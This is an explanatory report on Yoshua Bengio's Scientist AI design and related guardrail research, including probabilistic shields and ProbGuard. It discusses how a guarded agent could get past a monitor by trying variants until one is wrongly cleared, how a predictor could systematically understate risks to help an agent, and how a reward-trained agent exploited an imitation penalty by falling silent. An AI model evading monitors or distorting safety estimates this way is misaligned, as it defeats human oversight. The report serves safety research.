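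This reply applies equally to a count that favours safety. The theorem allows for it by including C_bad, which measures how far training departs from a random choice within a band, but the dispute is then about the size of C_bad. Training tends to favour certain networks over others with the same loss, often those that follow simpler rules. Ten thousand coordinated errors look like an enormous coincidence if we count answers, but much less unlikely if we count rules, because "understate the risk of anything that helps this agent" is one short rule for a network that can already identify what helps the agent.

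Only the part of Bengio's argument about reward holds up. Training that rewards outcomes will search for networks that achieve them, however rare those networks are, and his design removes that search. This is a good reason to expect fewer dangerous Predictors than reinforcement learning would produce, but it doesn't give a value for C_bad.

### A goal inside the network

A network might still develop an *inner optimiser*, a process that searches for ways to achieve some goal, even though it was not trained to have one. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the source of the errors. To cause H, an inner optimiser would have to produce the same coordinated pattern of false reassurance as any other dangerous Predictor, and that pattern would be rare in every loss band. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a plan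 over many of them.

The reply about rarity is weak here, because an inner optimiser is the clearest example of a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors. Withholding memory may not help much either, because identical copies of a network can follow the same rule without communicating, just as two people with the same goal can act consistently without meeting.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 design, raises a related objection, that a model trained on human writing can play a malicious character. LawZero shares this worry and cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to show it. The Predictor is supposed to start from random weights instead of an existing language model, and to learn only from contextualised data. But Bengio and colleagues also want it to retain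 enough information to reproduce ordinary next-word prediction, so it will still need good models of liars and manipulators, even though the design removes the reward for acting like them.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose that public users be allowed to ask only factual questions, and none about what a particular agent would do. For example, a question about how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug would be refused. This limits what users can get the Predictor to imitate, but it doesn't establish what the network has learned.

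The post also warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with steps that include building an agent. The Predictor can't propose such a plan itself, because it only returns probabilities. But people or other software could propose one and ask the Predictor how likely it is to succeed, and the guardrail would then have to estimate the risk of answering.

### What the network knows but doesn't say

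*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has when people can't check the answer. Paul Christiano and two colleagues described it in 2021. A model might detect that a water sample is contaminated and still report whatever a human inspector would conclude, because the two answers always agreed during training.

Bengio doesn't claim to have solved this problem. He aims for something weaker, a Predictor that may withhold knowledge but won't confidently assert something false. He treats the Predictor as a classifier with three answers. A probability near 1 means "true", one near 0 means "false", and anything in between means "unknown". "Unknown" is a safe answer for a guardrail, which can respond by blocking the action.

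Future harm is uncertain, so we can rarely give a definite answer to whether it will occur. Bengio proposes asking about its probability instead. The prior and the data determine the posterior probability of harm, so whether it lies between 90% and 95% is a mathematical question that a system with enough computing power could answer.

The 2026 paper includes a result of this kind. With a tolerance of 10%, the Predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability above 95% when the exact posterior is below 90%, or a probability below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of deployment queries on which it fails tends to zero as training continues. However, they assume that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on those queries, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The result also concerns the average query, while an agent looking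 for loopholes would choose unusual ones.

Bengio and colleagues offer the Explainer as further protection. The Predictor assigns a probability to each step of an explanation, and these probabilities determine the final answer. A plausible story that doesn't support its conclusion should therefore lead to inconsistent probabilities, which the training penalises. This is a better check than an explanation written after the answer, but it covers only knowledge that the network can put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that an inner optimiser could produce coherent explanations and still distort the answers that matter for safety. In that case they rely on the theorem, and therefore on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell.

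### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose the Predictor has to forecast whether a bank will fail. If the scaffold releases a forecast of a 5% chance of failure, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it releases 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time, so either forecast is perfectly calibrated.

Training a predictor on the accuracy of its forecasts after their release would favour the forecast that causes a bank run. With a logarithmic score, the average penalty is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. The predictor would learn to cause bank runs even though nobody rewarded it for causing them.

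Bengio and colleagues avoid this by separating the forecast from the decision to release it. They ask the Predictor, for various values of q, how likely the bank would be to fail if the scaffold released q. The Predictor gets credit for answering each of these questions accurately, and none for which q the scaffold releases. The scaffold then looks for a value that remains correct after release:

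q = P(failure | the scaffold releases q)

Here both 5% and 99% qualify, and a written rule that people can inspect determines which is used. The rule could select the value with the lower risk of harm or, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, the one that commits to the least about the future.

Sometimes no forecast would stay accurate once released. Suppose that drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, so that the actual chance is 20% after such a forecast and 80% after any other. No forecast then matches the actual chance. The scaffold can release the forecast with the smallest error or release none.

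This seems a sound way to remove the incentive, provided that the Predictor can answer the hypothetical questions. Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem, because the data only show what happened after the forecast that was released, not what would have happened after a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, but it isn't clear how well what the Predictor learns from them would apply to a bank run.

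The forum post goes further and doubts that any system can learn what causes what without acting in the world. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The data would also include other people's experiments, which help if someone has run the relevant one. If no one has, two causal theories may fit the data equally well, and Fornasiere and colleagues say the system should then average over both, with no drive to find out which is right. This makes the system safer but less useful as a scientist.

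### Whether "X is true" means that X is true

Every factual query depends on the network learning the intended meaning of factual syntax. In most fields outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data are communication acts. The network could learn that "The tap water was safe" means something like "A careful official would conclude that the tap water was safe". This reading would match the intended one wherever officials are right.

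Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to use the factual form in every field, because one possible explanation for each claim in the data is that the claim is true. They also argue that an unusual meaning would take longer to describe. In his talk, Bengio said that drift in the meaning of hidden variables might be the hardest part of the programme, and that he couldn't completely rule out such drift.

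Besides the tests with paraphrases and translations, the 2026 paper suggests asking the same question in factual form and as a question about what someone would say, then checking that the answers differ where they should. Researchers could also look for contradictions and test the factual form in fields where the training data consisted almost entirely of claims. These tests would catch many failures, but they are least informative where nobody knows the right answer, and that is where people would most want to rely on the Predictor.

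### What the authors exclude, and what would refute them

Bengio and colleagues leave several dangers outside the theorem besides honest errors, misuse and hazards that the posterior misses. These include deliberately manipulated data or priors, queries designed to fool the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors. The theorem also doesn't establish that agents built on a Predictor are safe, even if the Predictor itself is harmless.

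One proposed test could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, sort them into bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. If they found many in one band, any claim of a tiny R_shell for that kind of harm would be false. Methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help researchers find Predictors in bands where random weights almost never fall.

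A similar experiment could test C_bad. Researchers would choose a harmless property to stand in for danger. They would then compare Predictors with equal losses and check whether anything that influences the optimiser, such as the gradients, predicts which ones have that property. A strong correlation would suggest that training could also concentrate on dangerous Predictors by accident.

Such experiments would probably have to start with small problems, because the definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate for realistic problems. Bengio and colleagues accept that failing to find dangerous Predictors can't certify that they are rare. By the 3/n rule, a thousand independent training runs without a dangerous result would support a probability below 0.3%, which is a far weaker bound than 10⁻²⁰. Any stronger claim would need an argument about the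 structure of the errors that accounts for common causes.

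## Can a cautious predictor make a capable agent safe?

A Predictor only returns probabilities, but most customers want AI systems that carry out tasks. Developers can use a Predictor to build such systems in two ways. A separate agent can propose actions, and a guardrail can block them based on the Predictor's risk estimates. Alternatively, a scaffold can query the Predictor about many possible actions and carry out the best one, without a separate agent.

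### Vetoing another system's actions

On his website, Bengio describes the veto as a way to reduce the risk from agents that nobody has reason to trust. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the consequences before the patch goes out.

A veto stops one action but doesn't change the agent's goals, so an agent that was trying to avoid being shut down will still be trying afterward.

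The theorem about the Predictor doesn't cover this situation well. It relies on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors, but an agent that searches for errors can coordinate them. Suppose that a Predictor with no goal wrongly clears one dangerous action in 1,000, at random, and that a harmful plan needs 20 dangerous steps. If the agent proposes each step once, the chance that all 20 pass is 10⁻⁶⁰. If the agent keeps trying new variants of each step until one passes, it needs about 20,000 proposals to get all 20 steps cleared.

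Bengio accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that defending an imperfect guardrail against a completely adversarial agent is "hopeless".

Certifying an agent as safe once would let developers stop checking its actions, but *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can correctly judge every agent. For any algorithm that always answers "safe" or "unsafe", someone can write an agent that runs the algorithm on itself, makes only harmless requests if the answer is "unsafe", and makes a forbidden request if the answer is "safe". Either answer is therefore wrong for this agent.

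The result is weaker than the title suggests. The proof relies on an agent that can run the checker, and it doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "unknown", because such a checker can reject that agent. In simple cases, the proof also doesn't rule out a guardrail that checks individual actions, because the guardrail can check a forbidden request before it is carried out. The problem returns when an action hands control to another program. For example, to judge whether an agent may install a program, the guardrail has to predict what the program will do.

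### Choosing actions by asking about them

Suppose the pressure at the water-treatment plant has dropped, and a scaffold queries the Predictor about three responses. The last column assumes that success and contamination are independent.

| Action | Restores pressure | Contaminates water | Restores pressure without contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bypass | 95% | 8% | 87% |
| Restart the pump | 80% | 0.5% | 80% |
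| Wait | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |

Bengio says that a scaffold can turn a Predictor into an agent by using it to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. But a scaffold that only maximised this joint probability would open the bypass despite an 8% risk of contamination, because the extra chance of success outweighs that risk. With a separate 1% limit on the risk of contamination, the scaffold would restart the pump instead. So the guardrail is still necessary when the same Predictor is used to choose the actions.

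The goal now comes from the user's instruction and the scaffold's code. The scaffold supplies the affordances and goal-directedness that Fornasiere and colleagues limit in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, so that people can read what the system is maximising. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights. But a written goal can still be bad, and an auditor who approves the rule "choose the action most likely to succeed" may have little idea which actions it will select.

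Bengio and colleagues intend their requirement to be enough for the limited scaffold in their paper, and they leave richer agents to future work. The problem with the veto recurs in richer agents, because a scaffold that compares thousands of plans is in effect also searching for the Predictor's errors.

### Bengio's outline of a safe agent

In the same interview, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent with the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor. He outlined the argument but did not give a proof. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the Predictor theorem, describes such extensions as current research.

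In his design, one neural network serves as both the *policy*, which gives probabilities for actions, and the guardrail, which gives probabilities of harm. Because the developers train both, they can avoid optimising the policy in situations where the harm estimates are unreliable. The network also estimates its own error, so the guardrail can reject questions that the network can't answer well.

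The guarantee doesn't formally depend on those error estimates, according to Bengio. It comes from the kind of reasoning behind the Predictor theorem. A network with random weights can't carry out a difficult harmful plan, and learning to do so would require large deviations from the Bayesian target, which training penalises. He also mentions adding noise to the training process. The outline needs several assumptions:

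- The developers control the training of both the policy and the guardrail.
- They train the network from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantee.
- The network learns from recorded experience, which can come from any agent, and training never rewards it for the effects of its own outputs.
- The harm is so difficult to bring about that a random network would almost never cause it.

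The last assumption excludes harms that are easy to cause, such as deleting a database. More importantly, a random network can't do anything useful either. Training has to produce an agent that can plan, write software and persuade people, and these skills serve harmful goals as well as the user's. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous networks are rare among equally accurate networks for the Predictor. To extend this argument to an agent, they would need to show the same for equally competent networks, which seems harder.

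Training an agent and its guardrail together means the guardrail no longer faces a hostile opponent, but the two may share the same mistakes because they use the same weights. A network that misunderstands how a chemical behaves may both overrate a plan that uses it and underrate the danger. The host Rob Wiblin therefore goes too far when he writes, in his summary of the interview, that an agent trained jointly with its guardrail can't "jailbreak" it.

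### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an idealised agent that maximises its reward under the worst plausible hypothesis. The agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total passes a level β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses. At the treatment plant, where the posteriors were 0.90 for a sound pipe, 0.08 for a worn seal and 0.02 for wrong drawings, the agent would keep the first two hypotheses if β were 0.95 and all three if β were 0.99.

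An agent this cautious might never try anything, so it has a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent compares a pessimistic estimate of how well it would do with an estimate of how well the mentor would do, and lets the mentor act when the second is higher. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

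They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to list the events in advance. The proof assumes that every hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs, then predicts the lowest possible reward forever. Until E happens, the twin fits the data exactly as well as the original. If β is high enough, a twin stays in the agent's set of hypotheses, and the agent avoids E because of the reward the twin predicts.

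These twins resemble the exceptions that paralyse a guardrail with a very low α, such as the hypothesis that flushing pipe 7 today would poison the water supply. Cohen and Hutter use the twins to keep the agent cautious, and use the mentor to limit how many useful actions it gives up as a result. If the mentor flushes pipe 7 and nothing bad follows, the twins that predicted disaster become improbable, and the agent can flush the pipe too.

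This is the most direct answer to overcaution in this line of work, but it makes safety depend on the mentor. The theorem doesn't protect against a mentor who causes a disaster or does something whose damage appears only years later. The agent also treats good and bad novelties alike, so it may have to wait for someone else to try a new cure first. It also needs unlimited computing power, and the hypotheses it considers must include the true one.

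### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Instead of pursuing rewards, an agent could copy what a trusted person would do. But one early mistake can lead the imitator into situations that the person would never have reached, where it has nothing to copy. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda address this by having the imitator ask for help.

The imitator's hypotheses are possible descriptions of the person's behaviour. It shortlists them with the α rule that the Bayesian oracle paper later used for risks, then gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted hypothesis gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator prompts the person to act and learns from what she does.

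Suppose that two hypotheses about a plant operator are on the shortlist:

| | Wait | Flush the pipe | Call a supervisor | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Hypothesis B | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Imitator | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

If either hypothesis is true, the imitator never chooses an action more often than the operator would. When we include the times she acts after a request, an action is at most 1.3 times as likely as if she had been in charge, and an action she would never take will never happen. Cohen and colleagues extend this to whole sequences of events, showing that anything sufficiently unlikely under the operator's control remains unlikely under the imitator's.

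The requests become rarer as the imitator learns. The paper proves that the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities has a finite expected value, which forces the probability towards zero. But the total number of requests can still be infinite. If the probability at step t were t to the power −0.4, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps and go on asking forever. The bound also loosens as α shrinks or as the true description of the person becomes less probable under the prior. A description of a real person would be extremely long, so the theorem may allow more requests than anyone could answer.

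An imitator of this kind is also only about as capable as the person it copies, although it could be faster and cheaper.

### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers who want more than imitation can train an agent for reward and penalise it for behaving differently from an imitator. This is common with language models, where the penalty is usually the relative entropy between the agent's probabilities and those of the original model, which learned to predict human text.

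Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Stuart Russell show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this can fail when the imitator is Bayesian. The imitator is uncertain what a person would do in a situation that has never occurred. It gives some probability to the hypothesis that the person would behave normally until then and afterwards follow some simple rule, such as "always press the red button", because no past observation counts against that hypothesis.

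Suppose the new situation and the rule take 20 bits to describe. The hypothesis has a probability of roughly 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. An agent that brings about such a situation and follows the rule incurs a penalty of about 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. It incurs this only once, because each press of the button makes the imitator more confident that the person would press it again. The penalty averages 0.0014 per action over 10,000 actions. The agent's relative entropy measured against the real person, who would never behave like this, is infinite.

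Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. Mixtral simulated conversations between a teacher and a student. An agent learned to write the teacher's lines and earned more reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. A limit on total relative entropy kept the agent close to Mixtral's predictions. The trained teacher often said nothing. Real teachers don't teach in silence, but silence is a simple pattern, and after a few empty replies Mixtral predicts more of them. Lengthening the conversations under the same total limit, which allows less divergence per word, did not restore normal teaching.

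This evidence is limited because the experiment involved one model and one reward, and the failure it produced, silence, is harmless. According to the paper, current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. The experiment still supports the mechanism, since the agent found a simple behaviour that incurred little penalty and that the imitator would treat as likely once it had begun.

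The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's distance from the imitator that asks for help. If the true description of the person is on the shortlist, this imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the person's own. The agent's relative entropy from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its relative entropy from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. An action that the person would never take carries an infinite penalty. However, the shortlisted hypotheses disagree most in new situations, so the agent would ask for help much of the time in those situations.

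This result shows that a small total deviation from a Bayesian target can permit very strange behaviour, which matters for Bengio's outline because it also relies on penalising such deviations. The result doesn't refute the outline, because the Scientist AI network has to estimate harm as well as predict actions, and staying silent in a lesson or pressing the red button would still have to pass the guardrail. But a safety argument for the agent would have to explain why small deviations can't also permit very strange estimates of harm in situations that have never occurred.

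### What caution costs

False alarms accumulate over long tasks. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, an agent has a 13% chance of finishing a 200-step task without an interruption. In the exploding-bandit experiment, the strictest guardrails prevented explosions mainly by stopping the agent from playing.

Sending doubtful cases to people prevents some useful work from being lost, but it takes reviewers' time. Suppose a service's agents take ten million actions a day, ten of which are dangerous. If the guardrail catches all ten and also refers 0.1% of the harmless actions, reviewers receive about 10,000 requests a day. At two minutes each, that is 333 hours of work. Only one request in a thousand is dangerous, so the reviewers may start to approve everything, and they would then no longer act as the mentor that Cohen's theorems assume.

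Several changes could reduce refusals without raising the risk limit. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an explicit estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates, so that the guardrail is strict only where those estimates are poor. A system could also look for evidence that would settle a doubtful case. Bengio points out that a good Predictor can calculate an experiment's expected *information gain*, which is how much the experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty. If a pipe is equally likely to be sound or leaking, a test that always tells the two apart gains one bit of information, and a test that gives the same result either way gains none. The guardrail would check the test for danger like any other action. This approach works only if a safe test exists, which is rarely the case for catastrophic risks.

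Wiblin estimated that adding a Scientist AI as capable as the agent it monitors would double the cost of training, and Bengio called that roughly right. Bengio thinks a guardrail could cost less because it specialises in predicting harm, but he also warns that a capable agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. The savings would therefore be smallest for the most dangerous agents, which need monitors closer to their own intelligence.

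Choosing actions by asking the predictor questions also takes a lot of computation while the system is running. To compare 100 actions, a scaffold needs 100 estimates of success, 100 of harm and one of the harm from doing nothing. If it averages each answer over ten sets of explanations from the Explainer, it needs about 2,000 evaluations per decision. Training a policy to propose good actions directly would avoid most of this computation, but the policy would then need its own safety argument.

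Bengio expects Scientist AI to be at least as capable as ordinary models, because it has to reason in explicit steps and learns causal relationships that still hold when conditions change. Wiblin doubted this, saying that if it were true, he would expect AI companies to be investing more in the idea. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

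Wiblin also worried about practical skill. Earlier language models had been trained on a great deal of knowledge but were still bad at using web pages, and developers had to train them much more to fix this. Bengio would train the network on records of what other agents did and what happened next. This should teach it a lot about tasks that agents already perform. It may not match an agent that practises, because practice produces data about the mistakes that particular agent tends to make. Bengio accepts that the system would need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from new experience.

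### Too late, or ignored

A safer design helps little if other developers release dangerous agents first. Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the most capable systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. In April 2026, Bengio said that LawZero had raised about 35 million US dollars from philanthropy. He thought that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, and that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. The money that Canada and Germany announced in September puts a proof of concept within reach, but not a full-scale model.

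Bengio's answer is to release useful versions early. LawZero would first fine-tune existing models and offer a guardrail that companies could add to their current monitors. This would reduce some risks and, he hopes, gain time to develop the safe agent. The plan is sensible, but the early version would have none of the guarantees, because the mathematics doesn't hold for fine-tuned models. It would also guard agents that somebody else had trained, which is the adversarial case Bengio calls hopeless. Like any other monitor, it would have to be judged by test results.

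A cautious predictor might still be better than the alternatives. Wiblin said Anthropic had decided to have its Mythos model monitor itself. He and Bengio agreed that an independent judge, built differently, would be less likely to protect the agent it was watching.

Some researchers would rather improve the methods that companies already use. Wiblin put their case with invented numbers: if patching current systems could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, that would be worth four times as much as a better design that cut it from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that society can afford both, and that the new design would cost a fraction of what companies spend now. Wiblin's comparison also depends on the patches working. If AI systems learn to hide their behaviour from tests, cutting the risk from 50% to 10% may be much harder than the example implies.

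Companies might also ignore a design that works. Bengio thinks that they take risks because they don't know how to be both competitive and safe, and that most would adopt a method that let them be both. A demonstrated safe method would also make it easier for governments to regulate the rest. Both depend on the safe agent costing about the same as other agents and performing about as well. If it refuses more tasks or asks for help more often, a company that uses it loses customers to one that doesn't. Bengio accepts that some developers would do the wrong thing anyway, and that rules would still be necessary.

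### An honest predictor in the wrong hands

Honesty would make the Predictor useful to criminals as well as doctors. LawZero writes that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer". The resulting Predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle, but it has no motivation to uphold the principle.

The guardrail is supposed to stop outsiders from exploiting this, for example by blocking answers about whether a recipe would produce a toxin. But whoever controls the scaffold could raise the risk limit, redefine harm or delete the check, and then ask which plan is most likely to succeed. Keeping the goals in readable code makes them easy to audit, but equally easy to change. Bengio acknowledges that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

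He has come to think that a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably a more likely catastrophe than an unintended loss of control, partly because he now sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate one another, and to share the benefits. *AI Safety* similarly treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

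Such controls could protect the guardrail from a single employee or someone who steals the model. They would do little against a government or company that also controlled the verifiers, so Bengio wants several countries to share authority over the most powerful systems.

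## What has been built and tested so far?

Engineers have built many systems that block an agent's actions when the calculated risk is too high, mostly for small environments that a computer can model completely. A few newer systems guard agents built on language models. The main tests have measured how often an agent broke a rule, or how accurately a monitor predicted that it would. They haven't measured whether an AI system deceives people or pursues goals of its own, so they provide only indirect evidence about misalignment.

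### Shields in small worlds

A *probabilistic shield* is a guardrail for an agent that learns by trial and error. It calculates risk from a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists every state of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea in Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. A full model of one maze had about 10⁵⁰ states. The danger from the ghosts doesn't depend on which dots are left, so the researchers left the dots out of the safety model, which reduced it to about 10¹² states. They estimated the probabilities by counting how often ghosts in small mazes moved in each direction, given roughly where Pac-Man was.

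A *model checker*, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such a model, then found the chance that a ghost would catch Pac-Man within ten steps of each possible move, assuming that Pac-Man made the safest choices after that move. At a strictness of 0.5, the shield allows any move at most twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest move has a 2% risk, for example, the limit is 4%. The researchers loosened the shield when the agent stopped making progress.

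The table shows the share of games the agent won during 300 games of training. A win requires collecting every dot without being caught, so this figure reflects both rule violations and skill.

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield still helped in the largest maze, where it raised the average score from −129 to 340. But with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to stop them from surrounding Pac-Man. Looking further ahead would have taken more computation and given errors in the ghost model more time to accumulate. Jansen and colleagues note that their results are valid only insofar as the model is accurate.

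Their shield also doesn't limit the total risk. It assumes that the agent will play safely after the current move, but the agent can take a somewhat riskier move every time. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and never interfere with an agent that meets that limit.

The proof uses a small example in which a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe button and a fatal one. The risk limit is a 50% chance of death. An agent that would press the fatal button in only one of the rooms meets the limit, while an agent that would press it in both is certain to die. The shield can't tell these agents apart, because its only information is which room the agent has entered. If it allows the fatal button in both rooms, the agent that would press it in both exceeds the limit. If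 it blocks the button in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that always meet the limit and allow as much as they can. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices that the agent proposed, and adds one to its list of allowed choices only if every agent that follows the longer list would stay within the limit. The new list takes effect in the next episode, because changing it mid-episode could let an agent exceed the limit.

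In one test, an agent managed a battery-powered device and tried to serve as many requests as possible without regard for safety. The limit on the chance of reaching a bad state was 5%.

| Shield | Chance of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | All |
| Allows a fixed increase in risk over the safest action | 47.9% | All |
| Allows only the safest actions | 0% | 77% |
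| Online shield | 4.7% | 84% |

The shield that evaluated each action separately made no difference here. The online shield met the limit, but it allowed only 7 percentage points more of the agent's actions than the safest-only shield, which permitted no avoidable risk. The benefit was much larger in a drone-delivery task with a 20% limit. There the safest-only shield allowed 16% of a reckless agent's actions, while the online shield allowed 73% and reduced the risk from 91% to just under 20%. In a slippery corridor with a 5% limit, both shields allowed only 2% of the reckless agent's actions.

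These figures measure rule violations in the same models that the researchers used to build the shields. They show that the mathematics works when the model is accurate and that an agent can still act under a limit on total risk, but they provide no evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

### Shields that learn the probabilities

Engineers usually don't know the exact probability of each event that can follow an agent's action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires them to know only which events are possible after each action. The system counts what happens as the agent explores, calculates a range for each probability, and updates the shield as the ranges narrow.

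Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield assumes the risk is 30% and blocks the action, which may prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would show the action is safe. An optimistic shield assumes the risk is 10% and allows the action, so the agent may collect the data by causing accidents. Cohen and Hutter's mentor was meant to solve this problem, since the mentor could try the action first.

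The ranges can narrow slowly. Brorholt and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, for one of their methods. If a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and all the ranges must be right with 95% confidence, then after 1,000 tries of an action, the range for each of that action's probabilities still extends about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. Reducing this to 0.1 points takes about 5.3 million tries. A learned shield of this kind might therefore enforce a limit of 20% fairly soon, but not one in a million.

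Experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show that a shield can break its safety limit when it treats the best estimate of each probability as exact. This supports the earlier argument for checking a set of models instead of one.

Other recent designs depend on different assumptions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety both during and after training, provided engineers know every probability relevant to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) presents a method that learns how a physical system moves and switches to a trusted backup controller when necessary. It has a proven lower limit on the probability of staying safe, but the backup controller has to exist before training starts. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't need a model of the world, but its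 guarantee depends on the accuracy of a *critic*, a learned function that estimates the risk of each action. Its theory also mainly covers worlds without chance events.

All of these designs aim to keep an agent out of states that engineers have marked as unsafe. A shield with a correct model works regardless of the agent's motives, which would help against a misaligned agent. But the agents in such tests are too simple to deceive anyone, and they can exploit a shield's errors only by chance.

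### ProbGuard and the unattended stove

Language-model agents are harder to shield because nobody can list every state of a conversation, a computer or a home. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) reduces the situation to a few yes-or-no facts that experts consider relevant to safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. The state is unsafe when the stove is on and the robot has been away that long.

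ProbGuard learns from recorded runs how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another. In the stove example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on, robot in kitchen", so the model gives this change a probability of about 17%. The result is a *Markov chain*. Unlike a Markov decision process, it has no separate actions to choose between, because the agent's usual choices are already part of the probabilities.

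While the agent works, a model checker calculates the chance that the agent will never reach the unsafe state. If this chance is 86% and the developers require 90%, ProbGuard can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the dangerous step that the model predicts. The agent might then turn off the stove before it leaves.

Wang and Wei tested this on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, with an agent based on OpenAI's small language model GPT-4o-mini. They recorded 30 runs of each task to fit the Markov chain.

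| ProbGuard's response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

ProbGuard's strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe runs, but also 82% of the tasks that would otherwise have been completed. At the 50% setting, the figures were 47% and 31%. A monitor that halted runs at random would prevent equal shares of both, so the gap between the two figures shows how well ProbGuard can tell dangerous runs from harmless ones. With gaps of 12 and 16 percentage points, its predictions are useful but don't distinguish the two kinds of run very well.

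Warnings worked much better, because a warned agent can often find a safer way to do the same job. They prevented 65% of the unsafe runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by 20%. But in this mode ProbGuard only adds text to the prompt and leaves the choice of action to the agent, so the good result depends on the agent following the rule once warned. A misaligned agent could ignore the warning, or use it to learn which actions get flagged.

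After the household experiment, which measured rule violations, a second experiment measured prediction accuracy with the self-driving software Apollo. Apollo doesn't use a language model, but ProbGuard needs only a record of what the monitored system does. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation, up to 38.7 seconds ahead.

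That figure comes from a setting that required a 70% chance of staying safe. At this setting, ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the early warnings don't show that it could tell unsafe drives from safe ones. At 50%, it wrongly flagged 75% of the safe drives. At 30%, there were no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and a hundredth of a second is too short for a driver or a braking system to react. ProbGuard can predict some violations well in advance, but its longest lead times in this test came with the most false alarms.

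### Whether the guarantee held outside the fitted model

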